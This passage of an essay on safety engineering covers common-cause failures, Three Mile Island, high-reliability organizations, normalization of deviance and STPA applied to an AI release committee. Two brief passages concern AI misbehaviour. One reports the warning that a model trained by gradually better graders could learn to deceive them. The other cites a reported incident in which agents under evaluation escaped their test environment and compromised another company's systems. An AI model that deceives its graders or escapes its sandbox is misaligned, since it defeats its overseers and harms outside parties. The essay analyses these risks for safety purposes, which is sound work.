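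In the same table, production pressure raises the risk by only 1 point in hospitals with good monitoring, so a researcher who studied only those hospitals would report that targets do little harm. That would be accurate for those hospitals, but a hospital with weak monitoring that relied on the result could end up with ten times its present risk.

Heinrich's percentages have another problem besides the missing data. If most accidents need both an unsafe act and an unsafe condition, they can't be divided into a share caused by each. Manuele prefers a rule from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85 percent of problems lie in the system and 15 percent with the worker, and says that more than 1,700 incident reports support a similar conclusion. Deming's rule is a better guide to where managers should look, but it has the same problem when used to divide blame.

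### Safeguards that fail together

Now suppose that the department has three safeguards against overlooking a gravely ill patient: the triage model, an automatic alarm and a doctor who reviews the list of people waiting. Tests show that each of them misses 1 case in 10. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same patient is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Out of 10,000 gravely ill patients, the department would overlook 10.

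But all three use the same electronic record of vital signs. For 5 percent of the patients the record is wrong, and then the model, the alarm and the doctor all miss the danger. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition disables several safeguards at once. Each safeguard still misses 1 case in 10 overall, exactly as the tests showed, so the calculation goes as follows:

1. Of the 10,000 patients, 500 have a wrong record, and all three safeguards miss all of them.
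2. Each safeguard misses 1,000 patients in total. So it misses another 500 among the 9,500 whose records are correct, which is 1 in 19.
3. If the safeguards fail independently when the record is correct, all three miss 9,500 × (1/19)³ of these patients, or between 1 and 2.
4. The department overlooks about 501 patients out of 10,000, or roughly 1 in 20.

That is fifty times as many as the first calculation gave, and testing the safeguards one at a time could not have revealed the difference. A fourth safeguard that read the same record would save one or two patients at most. A nurse who remeasured blood pressure by hand and also missed 1 case in 10, for unrelated reasons, would reduce the number from 501 to about 50.

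For an AI developer, the shared condition might be a language that a model and the two filters around it all understand badly, or a base model that the company used to build all three. Hendrycks's three layers could each stop 90 percent of harmful requests in a test and together still let through far more than 1 in 1,000.

It is debatable whether common-cause failure is non-linear. The wrong record is an ordinary cause with three effects, and an engineer can add it to a fault tree once someone has noticed it. But a shared cause means that the failures are not independent, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied together.

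### Effects that feed back

In the last example, a team at an AI company investigates anomalies, meaning odd behavior that users or monitoring software report. Twenty arrive every week. The team clears 25 a week while the backlog is below 100, but only 15 when it is above 100, because its members then spend their time sorting old reports, answering complaints about delays and redoing rushed work.

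With a backlog of 80 anomalies, the team is safe. It clears 5 more each week than arrive, so the backlog disappears after sixteen weeks. If 15 extra anomalies come in at once, the backlog rises to 95, then returns to 80 three weeks later.

If 30 extra anomalies come in, the backlog rises to 110 and the team slows down. It now clears 5 fewer anomalies each week than arrive, so the backlog grows to 115, then 120, and reaches 370 after a year if the rules stay the same. The second surge was only twice as large as the first, but the team recovered from the first in three weeks and will never recover from the second without help.

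This example has a threshold, at 100, and a feedback loop, in which the backlog slows the team and the slower team adds to the backlog. As a result, the event that started the problem is not what keeps it going. A manager who investigates after a year will find that the surge started the problem but ended 52 weeks ago, so preventing another surge would not fix the backlog. Borrowed staff could have solved the problem by clearing 11 reports in the week of the surge, but a year later they would have to clear 271.

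In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) built a more realistic model of the same kind. They started from the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The crew of one aircraft had to deal with a diversion, a legal limit on their hours, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and garbled messages from the tower. None of these was especially unusual in itself. Rudolph and Repenning wanted to know whether the number of such interruptions alone could cause a collapse.

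In their model, interruptions wait in a pile until the crew deals with them. The crew normally handles 10 units a minute, each roughly one mental step. Stress is the rate at which the crew needs to work divided by this normal rate, so a crew that needs to clear 15 units in the next minute has a stress of 1.5. Moderate stress makes the crew work faster, which shrinks the pile. Beyond some point, more stress makes the crew work worse, so the pile grows and causes still more stress.

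They then ran the model with a one-minute surge in interruptions. When interruptions arrived 100 percent faster than usual, the simulated crew caught up and returned to normal. When they arrived 120 percent faster, the crew seemed to cope at first, but after about seven minutes it was resolving fewer interruptions than were arriving, and its performance collapsed.

The collapse depends on Rudolph and Repenning's assumption that performance first rises with stress and then falls. This assumption comes from old experiments that gave mice electric shocks, and psychologists dispute how widely it applies, though Rudolph and Repenning argue that the evidence is better for urgent tasks lasting minutes or hours. Their simulation makes it plausible that crews have a threshold, but it doesn't show where that threshold is for any real crew.

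AI systems can have feedback loops too. Hendrycks describes a program that ranks advertisements by clicks, even though people click more on whatever is at the top. If the program corrects too little for this, a mediocre advertisement may stay in first place indefinitely because its position keeps attracting clicks. If it corrects too much, it keeps reshuffling the list.

### Is "root cause" obsolete?

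Hendrycks writes that safety engineers largely regard chain-of-events methods as overly simplistic and outdated, and that it usually makes no sense to single out one event as the cause of an accident. The examples above support the second claim. A death that required both production pressure and weak monitoring has no single root cause, and the surge that started the backlog is the wrong thing to fix. But several of the arguments against looking for root causes prove less than their supporters think.

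Ordinary theories of causation can handle combinations of causes. Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the accident would not have happened had that factor been different, and an accident can have any number of such causes. Graphical causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, are more precise. An analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effect and writes down a rule that gives the effect for every combination of causes. For the hospital's two problems, the rule is the table of risks. A wrong patient record is one point with arrows to three safeguards. The analyst can also include the backlog by drawing it separately for each week. This week's backlog affects how fast the team works, which affects next week's backlog, so the arrows never form a circle.

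The word "non-linear" is also used for linear accidents in which a small cause has a huge effect. This can happen even in a simple chain, as when the first domino topples a long row. The safety writer Sidney Dekker objects to the idea that causes and effects must be equal in size, which he attributes to Newton's third law. Hopkins replies that a finger on a trigger can kill someone, and that nobody finds this puzzling or thinks it contradicts Newton.

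Accidents can also happen when nothing breaks. Hendrycks cites the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When it extended its legs for landing, sensors in the legs registered the movement as contact with the ground, and the software switched off the thrusters too early. Every component did what its designers intended, so the accident shows how reliable parts can make an unsafe system. The chain of causes was also short and had an obvious fix, since software that ignored the sensors while the legs were unfolding would probably have saved the spacecraft.

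Investigators also have to decide where to stop tracing causes. Hopkins points out that every accident has infinitely many but-for causes, since an injured worker would have been fine if they had stayed home that day. Hopkins suggests looking for causes that someone can control. Heinrich's rule was also practical, but it favored whatever was easiest to prevent, so investigations that followed it nearly always stopped at the worker. Under Hopkins's rule, what counts as a root cause depends on who is asking. For the hospital's managers, the cut in rechecks in March is a root cause of the death in November because they can reverse it. For a regulator, a root cause may be the lack of a rule on how often hospitals must check on waiting patients.

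People who study combinations of causes still find the term "root cause" useful. *Causal factors and configuration paths for chemical occupational accidents* (2026) analyzes 154 cases in China to find sets of factors that produce accidents together, and it describes latent conditions such as a poor safety culture as root causes.

Giving up the search for particular causes would have drawbacks too. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, BP's own investigators reported finding no single action or inaction that caused it, only a complex series of failures, judgments and designs. That was very likely true, but it was also convenient for the company, and readers of such a finding should ask which of the many causes the company could have removed.

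### What the critics can reply

The critics can answer that a method's users will not necessarily look for everything it can represent. Any of the three examples would fit in a diagram, but someone has to suspect that the safeguards share a record before drawing the arrows. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) argues more generally that the assumptions in an accident model shape the procedure investigators follow, and therefore what they find. The Columbia board complained about the same habit among investigators. This is a good reason to train investigators differently, but it does not change the logic of causes.

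They can also say that a but-for cause of one accident may be a poor guide to the next. If the department is crowded and short of staff, a patient who survives one mistake may die of another. Hendrycks uses this argument to support working on background conditions as well as on particular events. Dekker goes further and doubts that studying past accidents helps much, because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins answers that prevention does not require prediction. The hospital needs to know only what would have saved this patient and whether the same change would be likely to save others. He agrees that hindsight distorts judgments of blame but considers it an advantage for learning. This seems too generous to hindsight, since knowing how an accident ended can also make investigators overrate the one path that led to it.

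Some machine-learning researchers reply instead that even when an investigation finds the right cause, the fix may disappoint, because systems whose parts adapt to one another are hard to control directly. For example, a city builds roads to relieve congestion, and the new roads attract more drivers. A hospital manager orders a recheck every twenty minutes, and nurses who have no extra time tick the box without looking at the patient. The researchers count neural networks among these systems. They advise against training a model first with careless human graders and then with gradually better ones, because the model could learn to fool the first graders and get better at deception as the grading improved.

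This is a serious warning about repairs, and neither Heinrich's rule nor Hopkins's accounts for it. But it is still a causal argument, because to foresee that nurses will tick the box, the manager has to understand why they do it. Most of the examples also describe a single attempt, judged by its first result. The manager can go back a week later, find that the boxes are ticked but the patients are no better observed, and then hire another nurse or drop the target. Calling a system complex because people have failed to control it does not explain the failure. The argument does establish that the manager has to go back and look at the patients rather than the boxes.

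## Why well-run organizations still have accidents

A hospital could investigate its accidents honestly, check that its fixes work and hire an extra nurse, and still have a patient die in the waiting room. Researchers disagree about how surprising that should be. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some technologies were bound to have accidents eventually. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, found organizations that had run such technologies for years with hardly any serious accidents, and tried to learn how they did it.

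### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted on March 28, 1979. Pumps pushed high-pressure water through the reactor core, which heated it. This water then boiled a separate supply of water in the steam generators, and the steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure of the reactor's water. The operators also used the water level in this tank to judge whether the core was covered, because no instrument directly measured the water level in the core.

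The accident went as follows:

1. At about 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but two closed valves, which the staff had probably forgotten to reopen after a test, blocked their water for eight minutes.
2. The reactor's water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of it out, as the designers intended, and the reactor shut down. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open and water kept escaping.
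3. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The light depended on the electrical signal to the valve, and not on the valve's actual position.
4. Two minutes into the accident, other pumps automatically began to inject emergency water into the reactor. But the level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators' training had taught them not to let that tank fill up. They cut the injection back.
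5. Steam bubbles formed around the core and pushed still more water into the pressurizer. Its level stayed reassuringly high while the core was running dry.

The operators closed a backup valve after two hours and 22 minutes, but more than half of the core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small releases of radiation had no detectable health effects.

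Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures in this accident and argues that the staff could easily have handled any one of them. The accident resulted from what he calls interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot readily see. For example, the relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators were used to a hot drain pipe. When the pipe grew even hotter, they dismissed it, although the extra heat should have revealed that the valve was open.

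Perrow's other condition is tight coupling, which means that parts depend on each other so closely that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other designs. In this accident, however, coupling probably mattered less than complexity. For well over an hour, the operators could have kept the accident minor by closing the backup valve, but they left it open because they did not know what was happening.

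Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) contains good evidence that somebody could have prevented the accident, although Perrow wrote that nobody could have. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had cut back the injection of cooling water in the same way. They did no damage because their reactor was running at about 9 percent of its capacity. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, proposed warning every plant with this equipment. The proposal was passed around the company for months, until a colleague asked the manager responsible about it at the water cooler and he answered, roughly, that there was no problem.

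Perrow replies that the manager had more urgent matters and that a warning stands out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and no one had a workable system for analyzing them. This explains how the warning got lost. But Babcock & Wilcox quickly sent it to all the plants after the accident, so the company could have sent it before. Perrow's argument is stronger as a claim that some plant in the industry will eventually have an accident, because fixing the known combination of faults leaves the next one unforeseen.

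### How safeguards can add complexity

The misleading light was a safety measure, which the plant had installed after the relief valve failed once before. Perrow gives several more examples of safety measures that caused trouble. So many alarms sounded during the accident that the operators had to turn some off. The backup cooling system leaked, so a supervisor who didn't trust it released radioactive gas instead. After the accident, experts told operators to keep injecting water. Within months this proved dangerous at another plant, and the experts changed the instructions back to something closer to the old ones. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow adds that tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown.

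A fourth check on the same faulty patient record would only be useless, but the safeguards in Perrow's examples make things worse by creating new ways for an accident to happen.

Safeguards can still be worthwhile on balance. The NRC credits the changes after Three Mile Island, including better equipment, new operator training and at least two resident inspectors at every plant, with reducing the risk to the public. It still ranks the accident as the most serious in US commercial nuclear history. Perrow's examples support preferring changes that remove interactions over changes that add equipment. Babcock & Wilcox, for example, set its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did, so that they depended less on the relief valve. Regulators made air traffic control less tightly coupled by introducing narrow routes and rules on how far apart aircraft must fly.

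Perrow classified industries by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since a failure in one part is easy to understand even when nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher or take back a bad decision. Nuclear plants, aircraft and space missions are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought society should redesign or abandon such systems if they could kill hundreds of people at once.

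Perrow also saw a dilemma in managing these systems. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the top of the organization can see the whole system. But if the system is also complex, control needs to be decentralized, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. Perrow doubted that an organization could centralize and decentralize control at the same time.

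### How aircraft carriers manage

The Berkeley group thought it had found organizations that did both. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, political scientist Todd La Porte, psychologist Karlene Roberts and physicist Gene Rochlin began their work in 1984. They studied air traffic control, a Californian utility's electricity grid and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organizations, meaning organizations that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

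*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how a carrier catches a landing aircraft. Cables across the deck hook the aircraft, and crews in four separate compartments set the engines that brake the cables. A setting that is too heavy can tear off the aircraft's hook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. The crew repeat the settings in two other places, and as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced staff thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

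An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking person on deck has a duty to stop everything on seeing a danger. Superiors may later criticize that person's judgment, but they will not punish a mistaken stop, and they often praise a correct one in public. This partly resolves Perrow's dilemma, because the hierarchy sets the schedule and trains the crew, while the people nearest the danger can halt operations.

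Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organizations, later summarized findings like these in five principles. The carrier practices in the table come from earlier observations by Rochlin and colleagues.

| Principle | A matching practice on a carrier |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Crew members monitor several radio channels for anything that departs from the routine |
| Reluctance to simplify | New officers question procedures that long-serving petty officers defend |
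| Sensitivity to operations | Many people in different places follow the same landing |
| Commitment to resilience | Most officers know other jobs and can take them over in an emergency |
| Deference to expertise | The person who sees the danger can stop flights, whatever their rank |

Preoccupation with failure is probably the hardest of these to keep up. The University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected* explains that success makes people overconfident and less willing to hear opposing views. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, people in reliable organizations assume every day will be a bad one.

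Critics object that the Berkeley group studied stable and well-funded organizations, which is only partly true of aircraft carriers. Nearly the whole crew changes about every forty months, and Rochlin and colleagues credit the constant retraining with keeping people from becoming complacent. But the work itself is stable, since the crew launch and catch aircraft hundreds of times on a busy day, and the Navy gives them months of practice before a deployment. When the Navy shortened one ship's practice period by just two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise.

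The group also chose organizations that already had good records, so it could not show that organizations with bad records lacked the practices it had identified. It studied only units within organizations, and *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that these units did not necessarily represent the organizations around them. The Enterprise had an excellent landing record but ran aground off San Diego around the same time, possibly in part because the Navy had combined two difficult exercises into one.

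Flight Safety Australia reports that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Over part of that period the Navy also adopted angled decks, lenses to guide landing pilots, and radar control of approaches, so the way the Navy is run accounts for only part of the improvement, and how much is unknown.

Air traffic control succeeds in a different way, because controllers deliberately stay far from the limit by keeping aircraft miles apart. Even there, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* finds a gap between the theory and what controllers do.

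### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. This history seemed a hard test for Perrow's theory because no American nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, so Sagan examined the near misses.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. Someone had wired the alarm wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, so pilots there heard the signal to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway.

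Another accident involved a bomber that served as a backup for communications. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if communications with the base failed, the crew could report whether it still existed. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with both the bomber and the base, just as they would have in a Soviet attack.

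Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found that training was often ineffective and that military units often failed to learn from accidents, because their own interests competed with safety. He later argued that redundancy can do more harm than good.

Sagan's cases show that dangerous interactions occurred in an organization that had strong reasons to prevent them. They do not settle which theory is right, because supporters of high-reliability theory can point out that officers caught the errors in time, while supporters of Perrow can attribute that to luck.

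Perrow's theory is hard to refute for a similar reason. If normal accidents are inevitable but rare, a long period without one is little evidence against the theory. In 1981 Perrow forecast about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years, but people can disagree about what counts as a near accident. It is also unclear which past accidents qualify as normal accidents. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that Bhopal and Chernobyl met Perrow's criteria, while Perrow, in his own entry, denied that either was a true system accident and blamed large, avoidable mistakes. High-reliability theory is hard to refute too, because disasters can't count against it if an organization is no longer classed as high-reliability once it has one.

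Leveson criticizes both sides for treating reliability and safety as the same thing. But in practice the theories conflict less than their supporters suggest. A designer can use Perrow's two dimensions to decide what to simplify or slow down, and a manager can use the Berkeley findings to run the resulting system.

### Moving toward the boundary

Neither theory explains well how an organization changes over time. Rasmussen's 1997 model does. In it, everyday work is a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organization goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers save effort to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary, which is usually the only one people can't see.

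In the emergency department, a nurse who is supposed to recheck waiting patients every twenty minutes might take twenty-five on a busy night. Nothing bad happens, and she has a few minutes for something else. Other nurses do the same, and eventually someone plans the shifts assuming rechecks happen every half hour. At each step the nurses notice the time they save, but the rise in risk is too small for anyone to notice.

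Several layers of protection make this movement harder to notice. If the triage model and the alarm catch the patients whom a late recheck would have missed, the late recheck seems harmless. When a fault in the shared patient record then affects both safeguards, the department suddenly discovers how much it had been relying on luck.

Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger showed the same gradual movement in an organization with many formal safety reviews. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, noted that each joint had a second ring, and judged the risk acceptable. They found more damage after later flights and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the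 normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing bad has yet come of it.

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued in a teleconference against launching Challenger the next morning because the forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

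In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) stress that the burden of proof had reversed. Engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, but now those who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. The data they presented that night did not help them, because they compared only the flights that had damaged rings and saw no clear pattern in the temperatures. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, the pattern became obvious. All four flights at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or warmer.

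Earlier success also seemed to support the launch. All 24 previous shuttle missions had come back. Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, which goes slightly too far. If one flight in five were fatal, 24 safe flights in a row would happen less than once in 200 tries, so the record was good evidence against a risk that large. But if one flight in fifty were fatal, 24 safe flights would happen

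0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62,

or 62 percent of the time. The record therefore could not distinguish a shuttle that was safe enough from one that would kill its crew on every fiftieth flight. It also counted every flight equally, although none of the earlier launches had been as cold.

Vaughan found that the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent, mostly followed the rules and sincerely believed it was safe. Perrow instead blamed large mistakes and considered the accident clearly avoidable. Vaughan better explains how the decision came about, but Perrow is right that the accident was avoidable, and aircraft carriers suggest how. A sailor on a flight deck can stop operations until someone shows that it is safe to continue. The Thiokol engineers were free to object to the launch, and did, but they had no such power to stop it. Kroll and colleagues similarly conclude that an organization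 that lets people dissent must also give their dissent a real chance of changing the decision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, because software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had needed to compete with a new Airbus model. Modifying the existing 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and could save airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. But the modified aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

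As Barkett and colleagues recount, MCAS was at first a minor system that would act only in rare situations, when the nose pointed steeply upward. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed and found acceptable. Meanwhile, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

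The technical part of this accident was fairly simple. One sensor failed, the software acted on its reading, and the pilots could not override the software, so Perrow's theory of unforeseeable interactions is not needed to explain it. The theory of gradual change explains more, especially how a company with fifty years of experience with the same aircraft came to approve a design that one broken part could defeat. It also explains how the regulator, which was supposed to notice such changes from outside, changed along with the company.

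### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such accidents and argue that all four operate in the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

Production pressure comes from competition among a handful of companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. False assurance from past success arises when a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, and people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are good. Structural secrecy means that information about danger fails to reach decision-makers simply because of how the organization divides its work. For example, a safety team may know about a danger that the team releasing the product never hears about. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left AI companies and publicly complained that products came first.

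The last mechanism is weakened independent oversight. Barkett and colleagues compare Boeing, which certified its own aircraft, with AI companies that write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. This mechanism is the best supported of the four, because the policies are public and anyone can see who enforces them. The evidence for structural secrecy is thinner, because people who resign in protest are not typical employees, although they may know things others don't.

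Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not prove their case. Departures of safety researchers, revisions of safety policies and gaps between test results and real behavior are consistent with a company whose standards are slipping, but also with one that is learning under difficult conditions. For example, a company might drop a test from its policy because the test delayed a release or because it turned out to measure nothing. Barkett and colleagues propose examining whether policy revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves, but have not yet done so.

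This admission weakens the paper more than its tone suggests. The three historical cases all ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it examined, from healthcare to rail, and they take this as a sign that the problem is general. But if nearly every organization under competitive pressure shows these dynamics, finding them at an AI company is little evidence that the company is closer to an accident than others.

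Another difficulty is that deviance requires a norm. NASA's engineers began with a design in which the rings were not supposed to erode, so Vaughan could show how far they had moved from it. AI developers have few such starting points. Barkett and colleagues recognize this and argue that it makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. They may be right, but never having had a firm standard is a different problem from losing one. Because a company cannot return to a norm it never set, the remedy is different too.

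The paper gives good reason to think that AI developers work under conditions in which standards tend to slip, but it does not establish that their standards have slipped, or by how much.

### Where AI development falls on Perrow's two dimensions

AI development is clearly complex in Perrow's sense. His signs of complexity include limited understanding, indirect information, feedback loops and connections that serve several purposes. Developers cannot reliably determine a model's aims by examining its internal parts, so they infer them from tests and logs, much as the operators at Three Mile Island inferred the water level in the core from the level in another tank. The same base model may also underlie many products, and sometimes the filters meant to check them.

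The coupling varies more. Perrow classed research and development firms, like universities, as complex but loosely coupled, and much of the work at an AI company still fits that description. A company can postpone a training run, delay a release or withdraw a model from its own service. But it cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, and it may have little time to react when agents act on live computer systems without waiting for approval.

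Even testing, which should be the most loosely coupled stage, can become tightly coupled. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation got out of their test environment and compromised another company's systems. The agents had not been released, but a connection that was supposed to be closed let the consequences spread beyond OpenAI.

Frontier AI development as a whole is therefore on the complex side, and it moves toward tight coupling as companies give agents more access and less supervision. Developers choose much of this coupling, whereas in a steam generator it is set by physics. A developer can require approval before certain actions, limit what an agent can reach, or release a model to a few customers first. These measures reduce speed, which is often what customers are paying for.

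The leading AI companies have the money that high reliability requires, and Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI are far more aware of these risks than NASA, the nuclear regulator or Boeing were at a comparable stage. But the companies lack a long history of doing the same thing. The Enterprise's crew could draw on 250,000 landings and on written rules that Rochlin and colleagues describe as a book of historical errors. An AI company replaces its models so often that its staff have little time to learn what normal behavior looks like, which they need to know to notice departures from it. They also have less time to practice between releases than a carrier's crew has between deployments.

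Another missing condition, the authority to stop, would be easier to supply. If safety reviewers at AI developers have no veto, as Kroll and colleagues report, a company could give them one immediately, though this would delay some releases. Experience takes longer, and a whole company may never acquire it while its products keep changing. Smaller units might, and the original research was about such units. For example, the team that isolates agents during tests repeats similar work every week and can agree in advance on what counts as an escape. Its most junior member could also have the right to halt a test.

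## Safety as a control problem

A person's right to halt a test is useful only if they can see that the test is going wrong and their order stops it. Leveson's general model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), builds on this idea. In STAMP, an accident happens when the people and machines responsible for keeping a system within safe limits fail to do so. This can happen even if no component breaks. The limits are called safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The control structure is the arrangement of orders and information that enforces these constraints.

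### Controllers and what they believe

Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown. They are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until sensors indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a 2012 accident in Moscow in which this protection played a part and no component failed. A Tupolev aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and, with little runway left, applied high engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

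A controller is a person, group or machine that makes decisions to keep a process within limits. In Moscow, both the pilots and the software were controllers. A control action is a command, such as the pilots' order to deploy the reversers. Feedback is information about what the process is doing, such as the signal from the wheel switches. A process model is the controller's representation of the system's state, which is a mental picture for a person and data for software. Both process models were wrong in Moscow, since the software's data indicated that the aircraft was still in the air and the pilots thought the reversers were working.

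Missing feedback can cause problems even when the controller is skilled. At the University of Graz, the pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but Leveson and Thomas think the best fix is to add the dip to the software.

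Control has a broad meaning in the sociotechnical systems view. Designers control a system through its layout, managers through procedures and schedules, and governments through regulation. Insurance, courts and culture also count as controls. A control structure records who can give which orders to whom, without assuming that anyone obeys. When the nurses in the invented emergency department tick the recheck box without looking at the patient, they give the manager false feedback, and the manager's process model wrongly represents the waiting room as well watched.

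STAMP's idea of control is so broad that, after almost any accident, an investigator can find somebody who failed to control something. This makes it hard to imagine an accident that would refute STAMP. A better test is whether people who use it find hazards before an accident happens.

### A release decision, step by step

Leveson and Thomas use STAMP as the basis for a four-step method of hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Suppose an AI company has a committee that decides when to release new models, and two analysts examine this decision. A real analysis would be many times longer than this example.

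The analysts first agree with everyone concerned on the losses they want to prevent, in this case injury or serious damage to people outside the company. Then they define the hazard: *the public can use a model whose dangerous capabilities exceed its safeguards*. A hazard has to describe a state of the whole system. "The evaluators make a mistake" would be a poor choice because it is only one possible cause, and listing it this early would distract the analysts from others. The analysts then reverse the hazard to get the safety constraint, that the public must never have access to such a model.

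Next they draw the control structure, with the most authority at the top. The table gives the same information as their drawing. The committee controls the model in public use, and the other two groups act on the committee from above.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Sets rules, orders the company to withdraw a model | The company's test reports, news of incidents |
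| Investors and large customers | Provide or withhold money, sign or cancel contracts | Release dates, sales, public rankings of models |
| Release committee | Starts a limited trial, releases a model, withdraws it | Evaluation results, reports of misuse |

Leveson and Thomas use the word "control" only for purposeful decisions. A market has no purpose, so the table lists the people in the market who make such decisions. Drawing the structure already reveals two weaknesses. The government relies on the company it is supposed to control for most of its information. Investors and customers can press for an early release, but they receive no feedback about danger.

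In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to the hazard in some circumstances. They take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe:

1. The controller does not give it when the system needs it.
2. The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long.

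Each unsafe control action, turned around, gives a requirement for the committee.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The committee does not withdraw a model after users have found a way around its safeguards | Withdraw the model or close the gap within a fixed number of hours |
| Given when dangerous | The committee releases a model whose dangerous capabilities exceed its safeguards | Do not release such a model |
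| Too early | The committee releases a version before the evaluators have tested that version | Wait for results on the exact version that will go out |
| Too late | The committee takes weeks to release a repaired model while the flawed one stays in use | Replace or withdraw a flawed model by a fixed deadline |
| Stopped too soon | The committee ends the limited trial before its users have tried the work that the public will give the model | Continue the trial until it has covered a list of uses agreed in advance |

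People can easily overlook the late repair because they tend to think of a delayed release as the cautious choice. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. This is plausible because a command is either missing or present, and a command that is present can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But there is no complete list of the circumstances, so somebody still has to think of possibilities such as users getting around the safeguards.

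The committee already knows that it must not release a dangerous model. This requirement becomes useful in the fourth step, when the analysts work out loss scenarios, which explain how the committee could violate it unintentionally.

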